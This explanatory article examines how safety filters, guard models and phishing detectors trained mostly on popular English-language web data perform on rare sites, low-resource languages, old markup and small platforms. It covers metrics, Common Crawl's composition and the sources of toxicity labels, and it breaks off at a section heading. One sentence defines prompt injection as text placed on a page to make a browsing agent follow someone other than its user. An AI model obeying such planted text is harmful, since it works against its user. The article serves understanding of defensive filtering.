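# Safety Filters Trained on Popular Websites: How Well They Work on Obscure Sites, Other Languages, Old Markup and Small Platforms

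## What safety filters do and what the long tail of the web is

A safety filter is a classifier or a rule that labels content or actions as harmful or harmless, so that a person or a program can remove, block or review them. People write rules, such as lists of forbidden words, by hand. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to tell one sort of item from another. Browsers, social networks and AI companies run both on more material than any staff could read.

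Most classifiers are trained on popular websites that are largely in English and built in conventional ways, but are then used on pages from across the web. The few sites with very many visits are called the head, and the vast number with few visits each are called the long tail. Languages and page formats follow the same pattern, with a handful accounting for most of the material and a great many that are each rare.

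### Four kinds of filter

The earliest way for a developer to filter is to remove documents from the training data before an AI system is built. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, learns from an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages, and a developer can take out those that would teach it how to make a virus more dangerous. The filter reads the plain text of each document and either keeps or removes it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter with two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms are kept without further checks. The rest go to a small classifier, which estimates the probability that each document is dangerous and removes those above a threshold. In the data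 for the last phase of training, about 9% of documents reached the classifier, which removed roughly half of them. Because the first stage takes little computing, the filter needs less than 1% of the computing used for training. However, a dangerous document with unfamiliar wording never reaches the classifier.

Other training-data filters use only one of these stages. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters that AI developers have published, covers both word lists and classifiers. One list contains sexual terms that developers used to clean C4, a well-known training collection. A word list gives a yes or a no, while the classifiers in the audit return a score, which the auditors converted to a yes or a no using each model's default threshold. Anyone who uses a default threshold is relying on a cutoff that someone else chose with different text in mind.

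Guard models work later, while people are using the AI system. They are language models trained to detect unsafe requests to the system or unsafe answers from it. The one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks only the user's request, before the main system receives it, labels it safe or unsafe, and gives the category of harm. Others also check the answers, and some have a third label for doubtful cases. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, describes guard models that sort text into safe, controversial and unsafe.

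OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier is never given the written policy it enforces. People label thousands of examples under the policy, and the classifier infers the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common. OpenAI's alternative is a guard model that takes a policy and a piece of content and outputs a verdict with its reasoning, so a gaming forum, for instance, could write its own rule about posts that discuss cheating. This should suit sites with few examples to learn from. But OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and the company runs small, fast classifiers first because the reasoning model is too slow and costly to run on everything.

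Detectors of malicious sites look for phishing pages, which imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords, and for pages that spread harmful software. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) describes several overlapping approaches. The most widespread is to check whether the page's address, or URL, is on a blocklist of known bad ones. Some detectors score the URL or the page's HTML, the code that tells a browser how to build the page. Visual detectors compare the look of a suspect page with that of legitimate ones.

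Safe Browsing, the service behind the warnings in Google's Chrome browser, combines several of these methods. According to Google (2024), its standard mode protects users only from sites already confirmed to be unsafe, while an optional enhanced mode also uses machine learning to classify URLs and pages. Most unsafe sites now exist for less than ten minutes, and Chrome used to refresh its local list every 30 to 60 minutes, so many appeared and disappeared between updates. In a newer version, described in Google's developer documentation, the browser therefore downloads a list of sites that are probably harmless and runs a live check on any URL missing from it. The live check is still a lookup, so it finds only sites that are already listed as unsafe. For suspected technical-support scams, Google says that Chrome also uses a small language model on the user's device to extract signals from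 the page, such as its apparent purpose, and that Safe Browsing then makes the final decision.

AI agents click, type and submit forms in a browser on a user's behalf. An agent can do damage on a harmless page, such as by ordering the wrong thing, so a filter for agents has to judge actions. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,939 labelled actions from 193 websites for training and testing such filters. The filter reads the agent's proposed action and the state of the page, which can include the HTML, a screenshot, the URL and the accessibility tree (an outline of the buttons and fields that browsers provide for tools such as screen readers). It outputs SAFE for actions with only trivial effects, such as following a link, LOW for minor and reversible ones, such as putting an item in a cart, and HIGH for consequential ones, such as sending an email or deleting an account.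 The user chooses whether the agent should pause at LOW or only at HIGH. Zheng and colleagues kept 15 of the sites, all rarely visited, out of the training data as a separate test. Other agent filters scan the page for prompt injection, which is text placed there to make the agent follow instructions from someone other than its user.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers give each item a score, often between 0 and 1, and flag it if the score is above a threshold. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic scored training documents for dangerous information about weapons of mass destruction and settled on a threshold of 0.939. A higher threshold flags fewer harmless items but misses more harmful ones. Suppose a filter scores 1,000 pages, 50 harmful and 950 harmless. The figures below are invented.

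| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pages flagged | 30 | 45 |
| Harmful pages missed | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless pages flagged | 10 | 55 |
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
| Precision | 75% | 45% |
| False-positive rate | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Recall is the share of harmful pages that the filter flags, here 30 of 50 at the higher threshold and 45 of 50 at the lower. Precision is the share of flagged pages that are harmful, which is 30 of 40 at the higher threshold and 45 of 100 at the lower. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that the filter flags, which rises from 10 of 950 to 55 of 950 when the threshold is lowered. Lowering the threshold therefore catches 15 more harmful pages but also flags 45 more harmless ones.

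F1 combines precision and recall in one number, twice their product divided by their sum. In this example, lowering the threshold reduces F1, although someone who mainly wants to avoid missing harmful pages would still prefer the lower threshold. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful page gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. With 50 harmful and 950 harmless pages there are 47,500 such pairs, and if the harmful page scores higher in 44,650 of them, the AUC is 0.94, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

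Real filters show the same trade-off on a larger scale. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports tests of 14 guard models on 79,331 English texts. Recall ranged from 16% to 84%, with the highest score going to Alibaba's Qwen Guard. Qwen Guard is one of the models that can label a text "controversial", and it ranks first only if that label counts as unsafe. If the label counts as safe, recall drops to 47% and precision rises from 69% to 89%. Harsh and colleagues defend counting it as unsafe on the ground that a miss is worse than a false alarm, and F1 is also higher that way, at 0.76 against 0.61. But their figures imply that this choice raises the false-positive rate from about 7% to about 46%. The rate would probably be lower on everyday material, because many of the harmless texts in this test were borderline, but few services could tolerate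 anything close to 46%.

Another weakness of precision is that it depends on how common harm is. More than half of the texts in that benchmark were harmful, compared with 5% of the pages in the invented example. If only 10 of the 1,000 pages in the example were harmful, the filter at threshold 0.5 would catch 9 of them and wrongly flag about 57 others. Its recall and false-positive rate would not change, but its precision would be 14%. A precision figure from one part of the web is therefore a poor guide to precision in another part where harm is rarer.

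Even high recall is not always enough. Zheng and colleagues point out that a recall of 95% still lets through one in twenty risky actions, which is hard to accept when the action is a payment.

### How concentrated web traffic is

Ruth, Fass and colleagues (2022) provide the best direct measurement of how web traffic is distributed across sites in *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web*, using data from several hundred million Chrome users. On Windows computers, one site received 17% of page loads worldwide, and six sites received a quarter. The top 100 received just under 40%, the top 10,000 around 70%, and the top million over 95%. They looked for a natural boundary between the head and the tail and found none, so any cut-off is a convention.

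Xavier (2024), in *The Web unpacked*, used estimates of monthly visits from the analytics company SimilarWeb and arrived at a different pair of figures: half of all traffic goes to about 3,000 domains and 80% to about 255,000. (A domain is a site's registered name, such as wikipedia.org.) The second of these needs some care. SimilarWeb's data were complete only for the top 254,661 domains, and to know what share of the total they received, Xavier had to estimate the traffic of all the others. Visits fell with rank along a fairly steady curve, a power law:

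visits ≈ constant × rank^−1.19

A domain ten times further down the ranking thus gets about a fifteenth of the visits. Xavier extended this curve to all 354 million registered domains. Half of all traffic would then go to about 62,600 domains with the gentlest slope the data allowed, or about 1,300 with the steepest. Xavier considers the gentle slope implausible, because it would give even the last domain in the ranking 341 visits a month, and many registered domains have no website. The size of the tail in this estimate is still an extrapolation, because the data covered only 255,000 domains.

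*On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, 2025) gives a third figure, crediting the top 10,000 websites with about 70 to 80% of global traffic and citing the Chrome study. In that study, each country's own top 10,000 sites account for 70 to 80% of traffic within that country, while the single worldwide top 10,000 accounts for about 70%. Akiwate and colleagues combined the top 10,000 lists of 150 countries and got 588,000 domains, so the national lists together cover far more sites than the worldwide list.

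The share of web use that goes to the most popular sites depends on whether use is measured in page loads or time. In the Chrome data, the top 100 sites have just under 40% of page loads on Windows but over 60% of the time people spend. *How Americans Spend Their Time Online* (Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues, 2026) measured only time, among American desktop users, and found that ten platforms take about half of it. Gmail alone takes 16.4%. Lazer explains in Northeastern University's *Gmail first, everything else later* (2026) that people do a search and move on, whereas in email "hours disappear". The top 100 sites took close to 70% of the time, and the other 344,653 sites in the study shared 31.5%, according to PPC Land's *Gmail alone beats 300,000 sites as Alphabet takes 35% of desktop time*.

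The samples also differ. The Chrome study covers people who agreed to share their browsing history. The American study covers 4,608 volunteers and excludes their phones, work computers and private browsing. A group that small can visit only a tiny part of the tail. These differences affect how concentrated traffic appears, though nobody disputes that it is highly concentrated. Still, about three in ten page loads go to sites outside the worldwide top 10,000, and a filter's average result will look quite different depending on whether one counts sites or visits.

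### Four meanings of "long tail"

"The long tail of the web" originally meant rarely visited websites, and this is the meaning that traffic figures describe. Researchers who work on filters use the phrase for three other things, and they do not always say which one they mean.

The long tail includes low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data to train on. A language can have tens of millions of speakers and still be low-resource. The long tail also includes pages with unusual markup or encoding. Before a filter can read a page, software has to turn the HTML into plain text. This step, called text extraction, can go wrong when the page uses a layout from the 1990s, stores its letters in an outdated character code or puts its words inside an image. Small platforms, such as forums, chat servers and niche social networks, are also part of the long tail. Their members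 have their own slang and their moderators have their own rules, so what counts as harmful can depend on the platform, as on a gaming forum that forbids talk of cheating.

An item can be rare in one of these senses and common in another. A country's leading news portal may have millions of readers but be written in a language that barely appears in a filter's training data. Ruth and colleagues found that of the roughly 24,000 sites in the top 1,000 of at least one country, more than half were not in the top 10,000 of any other, so a site can be popular in one country and part of the long tail everywhere else. A hobbyist's abandoned homepage in English is obscure and oddly built, but it is written in the most common language on the web. A small forum may run on the same software as thousands of others, so that only its vocabulary and rules are unusual. A new phishing page has an address that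 nobody has visited, but it copies the appearance of one of the world's best-known sites, so a detector that compares screenshots may have a match for it even when one that relies on the address has no record of it.

Rarity in traffic also differs from rarity in training data. A web crawl collects large numbers of pages automatically by following links, regardless of how many people read them, so it may contain thousands of pages similar to one that few people open.

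### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a filter was trained on and the data it is used on. The new pages may differ in subject, wording, language, layout or share of harmful content, and the patterns that separated harmful pages from harmless ones in training may no longer do so.

Chen and colleagues may have found an example. They had no labelled documents on which to compare their classifiers, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. On these, the best classifier, a large model working from written instructions, reached an F1 of 0.96, and a smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 0.94. When they filtered real training data with the smaller classifier alone, the score of the AI system trained on it fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. When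 they added the large model as a second step, the benefit disappeared and the system's score even rose slightly. They suggest that real documents differed from the synthetic ones, but also consider that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt. Their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Distribution shift can damage a filter to different degrees, and the metrics help show how serious the damage is. If every score on unfamiliar pages is 0.2 lower than it would be on familiar ones, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 will miss many more harmful pages. Harmful pages still score above harmless ones as often as before, so the AUC is unchanged and lowering the threshold fixes the problem. The damage is worse if the words or features the filter relies on no longer distinguish harmful pages from harmless ones. Both kinds of page then get similar scores, the AUC falls towards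 0.5, and changing the threshold doesn't help.

A filter trained on popular websites may miss more harmful content on the long tail, raise more false alarms, do both, or still work well. The result may also differ between an obscure English website and a busy one in Amharic.

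## Which parts of the web filters are trained on

Most safety filters are shaped by both a web crawl and a set of labelled examples. To build a guard model, a company takes a language model already trained on a crawl of billions of pages and trains it further on the labelled set, usually thousands or millions of examples that people or other models have marked as harmful or harmless. The filter can therefore inherit gaps from both.

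How much the labelled examples and the crawl each matter depends on the filter. A small classifier trained from scratch learns words only from its labelled examples. A guard model that works from a written policy depends much more on the crawl, because it interprets pages using what the underlying model has already learned. This also affects how a developer can fix a failure. If a guard model misses threats in Amharic because the underlying model handles Amharic very poorly, more English examples of threats are unlikely to help.

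### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives the archives away. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, which the nonprofit cites, looked at 47 large language models released from 2019 to 2023. Developers had used filtered copies of Common Crawl's data to train at least 64% of them. AI companies also run their own crawlers but publish much less about how those work.

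Common Crawl releases a new crawl about once a month. It reports that its June 2026 crawl contains 2.10 billion pages from 33.6 million registered domains, or about 62 pages per domain. The crawl covers less than a tenth of the registered domains in Xavier's estimate, but it includes far more obscure sites than any list of popular sites does.

The crawler learns of new addresses from links on public pages and from sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. It then has to decide how many pages to take from each site. When Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*, asked about this on Common Crawl's mailing list, the engineer Sebastian Nagel replied that each domain's harmonic centrality rank determines how many of its addresses the crawler samples. Harmonic centrality measures how close a site is to all the others, counted in links. Common Crawl (2026) gives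 the formula:

H(v) = sum of 1/d(v,u) over every other site u

Here d is the number of links on the shortest path between the two sites. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds 1/2, and a site with no path adds nothing, so a site that nobody links to scores zero. Suppose 40 sites link directly to a regional newspaper and another 2,000 are two links away. The newspaper's score is 40 + 1,000 = 1,040. Now suppose the newspaper links to a hobbyist's homepage, and nobody else does. Those 2,040 sites are each one link further from the homepage than from the newspaper, so the homepage's score is 1 + 20 + 667 = 688. A single link from a well-connected site can therefore greatly raise an obscure page's score.

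Common Crawl also calculates PageRank, an older measure that depends on how important the linking sites are. Spammers can inflate PageRank by building many sites that link to one another. Harmonic centrality is harder to manipulate this way, which helps most users of the data. However, a selection rule designed to resist spam probably collects fewer of the scam pages that a safety filter should recognise.

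In older crawl notices, Common Crawl lists starting points besides the ranking, including random samples of 3 million addresses of pages in 130 less-represented languages. In December 2024, it began inviting speakers of languages other than English to submit addresses.

A page's age also affects whether a crawl includes it. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler estimates how often each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that seldom or never do. A homepage abandoned in 2003 may therefore appear in one monthly crawl and be missing from many later ones. Developers will get few such pages from a single crawl and more if they combine dozens.

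### Popular sites are often missing from the crawl

The formula does not use visitor numbers, and the resulting collection looks very different from web traffic. The table shows how many pages the December 2025 crawl took from some of the domains on Common Crawl's list of the 500 largest domains.

| Domain | What it is | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| blogspot.com | Blogs on Google's Blogger service | 19,366,654 |
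| wikipedia.org | Encyclopedia | 4,326,288 |
| af.mil | US Air Force | 487,432 |
| noblenet.org | Libraries north of Boston | 462,412 |
| youtube.com | Video site | 273,565 |
| narod.ru | Old Russian homepages | 190,119 |
| neocities.org | Hobbyists' homepages | 78,587 |

A group of Massachusetts libraries has more pages in the crawl than YouTube. Facebook, Reddit and X are not in the top 500, so each contributed fewer than about 78,000 pages. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented, because the crawler follows site owners' instructions and limits the load it puts on their servers.

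The crawl is also much less concentrated than traffic. Its largest domain, blogspot.com, has 0.9% of the pages, while the top site in the Chrome data has 17% of Windows page loads. Hugging Face points out in an analysis of a later crawl that blogspot.com is really all the Blogger blogs combined. In December 2025 it consisted of almost 244,000 separate addresses, with about 79 pages each.

Some popular sites are missing because they have asked crawlers to stay away. A site owner can do this with robots.txt, a file that lists which pages each crawler may visit. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from the million most visited sites in September 2025. They found that 25.2% of the top thousand sites blocked GPTBot, the crawler that gathers training data for OpenAI. The share fell to 13.4% in the top 100,000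 and 10.6% in the top million. Among the top million, 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Compliance is voluntary, but earlier tests cited in the paper found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected the files.

Blocking also varies by type of site. Only 4% of shopping sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets. Among outlets that a media-rating site had judged highly factual, 55.4% blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those it had rated low for factual reporting. This could matter for safety filters, because careful reporting on terrorism or sexual abuse is among the harmless text that most resembles harmful text, and a model needs examples of it to tell the two apart. Blocking affects only new crawls, so developers who use older archives still have the text collected before a site blocked crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over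 20% of the text that one educational dataset had collected before 2024 came from domains that have since blocked Common Crawl from those pages.

Another result from the same study makes the skew look smaller. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took a random sample of one billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the September 2025 crawl and compared its languages and subjects with those of popular sites. The two were similar, except that the crawl had more German pages and fewer adult ones. So a crawl can have roughly the same mix of subjects as the popular web while taking its pages from different sites.

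Similar subjects do not guarantee similar language, though, and the missing sites matter for safety filters. Much of the abuse that filters have to judge appears in posts and replies on large social networks, which contribute little to the crawl. Private messages contribute nothing because the crawler visits only public pages. The shortage of adult pages also matters, since adult sites make up 20.3% of the thousand most visited sites but only 3.7% of the top million.

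### English in the crawl and on popular sites

English made up about 45% of Common Crawl's pages in a 2024 sample and 43% in the January 2025 crawl, where Russian and German followed with about 6% each. Common Crawl has acknowledged that its data "has always been biased towards English content". But English is, if anything, slightly more common on popular sites than in the crawl.

| What was counted | Share in English |
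|---|---|
| Pages in the January 2025 crawl | 43% |
| Million most visited sites, Chrome data, 2025 | 50.5% |
| Top million sites, W3Techs, 2026 | 47.3% |
| Top thousand sites, W3Techs, 2026 | 58.6% |

The Chrome figure comes from Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, and the last two rows come from W3Techs (2026), which surveys the technology that websites use. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the crawl figure counts pages and the others count sites. The Chrome data also contain too few Chinese sites because Chrome has few users in mainland China.

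Counting one language per site also leaves out translated versions. OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026), from an observatory of linguistic diversity online, reports that about a third of the million most visited sites are multilingual, with an average of seven languages each. Across all million sites, that is about three language versions per site. Even if every site had an English version, English would make up at most about a third of all versions. By this measure, Common Crawl overrepresents English relative to popular sites, but that result depends on how one counts a site with several languages.

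Small languages are scarce on the web by any count. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* gives languages' shares of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl. Software compiled the table from Common Crawl's statistics, without human review. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127% of the pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, has 0.0046%. In a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, that would be roughly 270,000 pages in Gujarati and 100,000 in Amharic. English would have more than 900 million if its share were still 43%.

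The figures for small languages are also the least reliable. Common Crawl labels each page's main language using a program that recognises 160 languages, so pages in any other language are mislabelled or left unlabelled. *CommonLID* (2026) tested eight language-identification programs on web text in 109 languages and found that they still perform quite poorly on many of them. Existing datasets may overestimate how well such programs work on low-resource languages, according to the paper. Earlier research found that even in English, these programs do worse on social media posts and non-standard varieties, the kind of writing that toxicity filters most often have to process.

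### From C4's patents to FineWeb2's Bibles

Developers usually remove duplicates, menus and pages that look like junk from a web crawl before training on it, often discarding more than 90% of the material.

Google built C4 in 2019 from a single Common Crawl snapshot and used it to train a language model called T5. Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) and found that Google Patents contributed the most text, ahead of Wikipedia and The New York Times. Some of the patents had been machine-translated into English, and others were scans that software had converted to text, with errors. Patents pass most quality rules because they are long, public and written in complete sentences. Google Patents still made up only about half a percent of C4, because the collection was spread over millions of sites. Just over half of the pages Dodge and colleagues located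 were hosted in the United States, although a page's host can be in a different country from its author.

C4 was almost entirely in English. More recent datasets cover many more languages, but for most of those the range of sources is very narrow. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) processed 96 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024 and set aside the roughly 40% of documents that their software identified as English. They sorted the rest by language and writing system into 1,868 pairs, so Arabic in Arabic letters and Arabic in Latin letters count separately. The resulting dataset had 5 billion documents, but only 203 of the pairs had at least 10,000. In 1,320 pairs, or about 70%, more than half of the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

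Penedo and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that many languages have little text online, and missionaries and volunteer encyclopedists have supplied much of what exists. The second is that software needs clean samples of a language to recognise it, and for many languages the only clean sample is a Bible translation. A program trained on scripture is likely to recognise scripture most readily and may miss a teenager's blog in the same language. The 70% figure therefore reflects both what is on the web and what the software could find, and these data don't show how much each contributes.

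The later cleaning steps probably narrow the selection further. About a third of the language collections were contaminated, meaning that over 10% of their documents contained none of the words typical of the language. In some low-resource collections, text from a larger related language can account for more than 90% of the documents. For the contaminated collections, Penedo and colleagues kept only documents that contained at least one of the typical words or had a web address that indicated the language. This made the collections purer, raising precision by almost 30% for some of the languages they checked by hand. But people who write informally often mix languages and spell words in their own way, so this rule may also remove some of their writing.

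In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) combined Common Crawl with the Internet Archive, which keeps its own copies of websites. Their smaller language collections also contained more Wikipedia and religious text than the larger ones. The choice of crawl mattered for some languages. For example, the Internet Archive supplied more Chinese and Persian text than Common Crawl, even though Common Crawl accounted for about 60% of the dataset.

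### What a model can learn about abuse from such text

The Bible has massacres, rape, curses and threats, and Wikipedia has articles on genocide and racial slurs. A language model trained on both in a given language can learn the words for killing and for many ethnic groups, and that people condemn murder. The Bible is also unusual in having the same verses available in hundreds of languages, which may help a model match words across languages. The model could then apply what it has learned about threats in English to a threat in a language for which it has no labelled examples.

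However, both sources are formal, edited and largely in the third person. Online abuse is often short, addressed to "you", misspelled, and full of slang that is only a few months old. Abusers also give ordinary words new meanings. Before and during the Rwandan genocide of 1994, propagandists called Tutsi people *inyenzi*, the Kinyarwanda word for cockroaches. A model could learn the literal meaning from a text about insects, and the hateful one from an encyclopedia article, if one exists in Kinyarwanda. A newer insult would appear first in comments and chat messages, and might take years to reach an encyclopedia.

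This suggests that a filter built on such a model would catch explicit threats in standard spelling more easily than coded or colloquial ones. It could also raise false alarms. If the word for "slaughter" appears in the training data only in texts about war, the filter may flag a farmer's post about slaughtering a goat as violent. These are inferences from the composition of the data, and measuring the effects would require tests on real posts in the languages concerned.

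Datasets in larger languages have more varied sources, but cleaning removes some of the most relevant text from those as well. Burchell and colleagues set their text-extraction tool to leave out readers' comments, then discarded every document shorter than 500 characters and every page on a list of adult sites. FineWeb2 also excludes adult sites by address, and it drops documents with fewer than two of a language's most common words. For someone who wants a model to write good prose, these are sensible choices. For someone who wants it to recognise abuse, they remove comment sections, short messages and pornography, all of which a filter will later have to judge. (Text extraction can lose other parts of a page too.)

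More text in a language could still help. *Opening the Gates to Online Safety* (Common Crawl, 2025) notes that language models give more unsafe responses in other languages than in English, and presents Common Crawl's work on low-resource languages as a way to reduce the difference. However, crawled text is unlabelled. A model can learn from it what a sentence means, but needs another source to learn whether the sentence breaks a rule.

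### Where labelled examples of toxicity come from

Many toxicity labels trace back to Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity so that websites can hide or review them. Its documentation defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw trained the service on millions of comments from online forums, such as Wikipedia and The New York Times. Between three and ten paid raters judged each comment, and the share who found it toxic became its label.

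Wikipedia's comments come from talk pages, where volunteer editors discuss changes to articles. The New York Times comments are written by readers under news stories. Both sites are among the most popular in the world, and both have moderators and an unusually high proportion of people who write in full sentences. So although the crawl is only loosely related to popularity, these labels come largely from the most popular sites.

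Jigsaw describes Perspective's sources as public comments. That excludes whole web pages, such as shops, medical leaflets and short stories, and the private messages in which a lot of harassment and grooming takes place. Perspective's definition of toxicity also leaves out politely worded harm, such as a calm recruitment text for an extremist group, and harm unrelated to rudeness, such as a phishing page. The service covers 18 languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian, but not Amharic or Swahili.

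The second filter uses labels from the same tradition but applies them to text much less like the text that was labeled. Dolma is an open collection of three trillion tokens of training text from the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit. To remove toxic passages from it, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, trained two small classifiers on the Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset, which Jigsaw had released for a public competition. The dataset's training portion contains about 160,000 English comments from Wikipedia talk pages, which is tiny compared with a crawl of two billion pages.

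People had marked each comment with any of six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. Soldaini and colleagues trained a "hate" classifier to recognise comments with at least one label other than obscene, and an "NSFW" classifier to recognise comments labelled obscene. They then ran both on individual sentences from Common Crawl and removed the text that scored above 0.4. Both classifiers had been trained only on comments by Wikipedia editors, but they were used to filter language model training data that included novels, sermons and product reviews.

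The dataset has few examples of some kinds of abuse. About 15,300 of the comments are toxic, but only about 1,400 are labeled as identity hate and 478 as threats. The threats all come from one website, so they include only a few of the ways people threaten each other. The dataset has no examples in other languages and no slang from after its release. It also has little sexual material beyond swearing, and Soldaini and colleagues note that their NSFW classifier detects obscene language, not sexual content in general. The classifiers are simple models that learn from words and fragments of words. They aren't built on a large language model, so they have no knowledge from a web crawl to help them recognize insults that Wikipedia editors didn't use.

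Jigsaw later widened its sources. In 2019 it released labels for nearly two million comments from Civil Comments, a discussion tool that about 50 English-language news sites had used before it closed in 2017. Many of those sites were much smaller than The New York Times, but the data still consists of English comments on news articles.

Labelled datasets also reflect the judgment of whoever commissioned them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observes that the people who label data often apply values that a manager or client chose. A rater who follows a definition written for newspaper comments will mark an insult as toxic even if users of a gaming forum would take it as a joke.

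Filters for other kinds of harm use different labelled sets, which have their own gaps. Developers of phishing detectors often take their harmless examples from lists of top sites, and safety examples in languages other than English are often machine translations. Chen and colleagues compared their weapons classifiers on synthetic documents rather than text from websites.

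## Three explanations of why filters fail on uncommon pages

The gaps in crawls and labelled sets suggest that a filter might fail on an Amharic forum or an abandoned homepage because it had too few similar pages to learn from. Some researchers think the bigger problem is that filters learn to associate harm with certain words and styles from the examples they do have. There is also evidence that filters cope with rare pages better than expected, and that faulty tests account for some of the reported failures. Each explanation implies a different remedy and a testable prediction.

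### Missing coverage

Builders of multilingual guard models tend to favour this explanation. In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness of general-purpose filters in Indian languages to a lack of good labelled safety data from the region. They built a dataset with about 25,000 training examples in each of ten languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, calls better multilingual training data "the most direct response" to such failures. Research attention is also uneven. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that safety researchers had studied English nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language.

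A little mathematics shows why rare pages suffer. Let x stand for a kind of page and loss(x) for the share of such pages that the filter gets wrong. Let p_train(x) be their share of the training set and p_use(x) their share of the pages that the filter meets in use. Training tries to reduce the expected loss on the training set:

L_train = sum over x of p_train(x) × loss(x)

Users experience the expected loss in use:

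L_use = sum over x of p_use(x) × loss(x)

If Amharic pages make up 0.02% of the training set, a filter could get every one of them wrong and add only 0.0002 to its training loss. But if Amharic pages make up 10% of the pages in use, the same mistakes add 0.1 to its loss in use.

In theory, a developer can correct for this mismatch without collecting any new data. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the derivation. Multiplying and dividing each term of L_use by p_train(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

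L_use = sum over x of p_train(x) × [p_use(x) / p_train(x)] × loss(x)

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. The right-hand side is an average over training pages, with each page's loss multiplied by its weight. A developer who trains on this weighted loss is therefore trying to minimize the filter's loss in use.

The method assumes that a page has the same correct label in training and in use. A post about cheating breaks this assumption if most sites allow it but a gaming forum forbids it, and weighting cannot correct a label that is wrong for the forum. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) points out that every kind of page the filter is used on must also appear in training. Otherwise, the formula divides by zero.

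Reweighting becomes unreliable well before p_train reaches zero. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training pages, 10% of the pages the filter will check are in Amharic, and the filter is wrong on 30% of Amharic pages. The table shows how precisely the developer can estimate that 30% from the Amharic pages in the training set. The figures are invented.

| Amharic pages in training | p_train | Weight of each page | Typical error of the estimate |
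|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 1 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 100 | 1% | 10 | 4.6 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.02% | 500 | 32 percentage points |
| 0 | 0% | Undefined | No estimate |

With two Amharic pages, the estimated error rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. It would average 30% over many possible training sets, but the developer has only one. The filter has a 49% chance of getting both pages right and therefore looking perfect on Amharic.

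Training on such weights is also risky, because each of the two Amharic pages counts as much as about 555 English ones. If the harmful page mentions a market and the harmless one does not, the filter may learn that Amharic pages about markets are harmful. Developers can make the weights less extreme, for example by taking their square roots, which Kimura and Hino describe as more stable but biased. The weight of 500 then becomes about 22, and the Amharic share of the total weight falls from 10% to about 0.5%, so Amharic pages again have little effect on the filter.

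Reweighting can make better use of a few hundred examples, but it cannot replace missing ones. Supporters of the coverage explanation therefore want developers to collect more examples, and they predict that targeted data will close the gap. The prediction would be wrong if a developer added thousands of good labelled examples in a language and the filter still did much worse in that language than in English.

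One difficulty is deciding what counts as targeted data. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) notes that the guard model PolyGuard was trained on 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, but that its builders did not directly study Bangla in Latin letters, Bangla mixed with English, or regional varieties of Bangla. The complaint is fair, because people do write in these ways. But if supporters blame every failure on slightly the wrong kind of data, no result could count against their explanation.

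Much of the data in these projects is also translated. Bramhecha and colleagues started from English and Hindi examples and used Google Translate to produce the other languages. A Gujarati set made this way contains threats translated from English or Hindi, but may have few of the threats that Gujarati speakers actually make. Bramhecha and colleagues also report that their filter works in six languages they left out of training, including Dogri and Konkani. If so, a filter can sometimes work in a language without training examples in it, which is hard to explain by coverage alone.

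### Surface form

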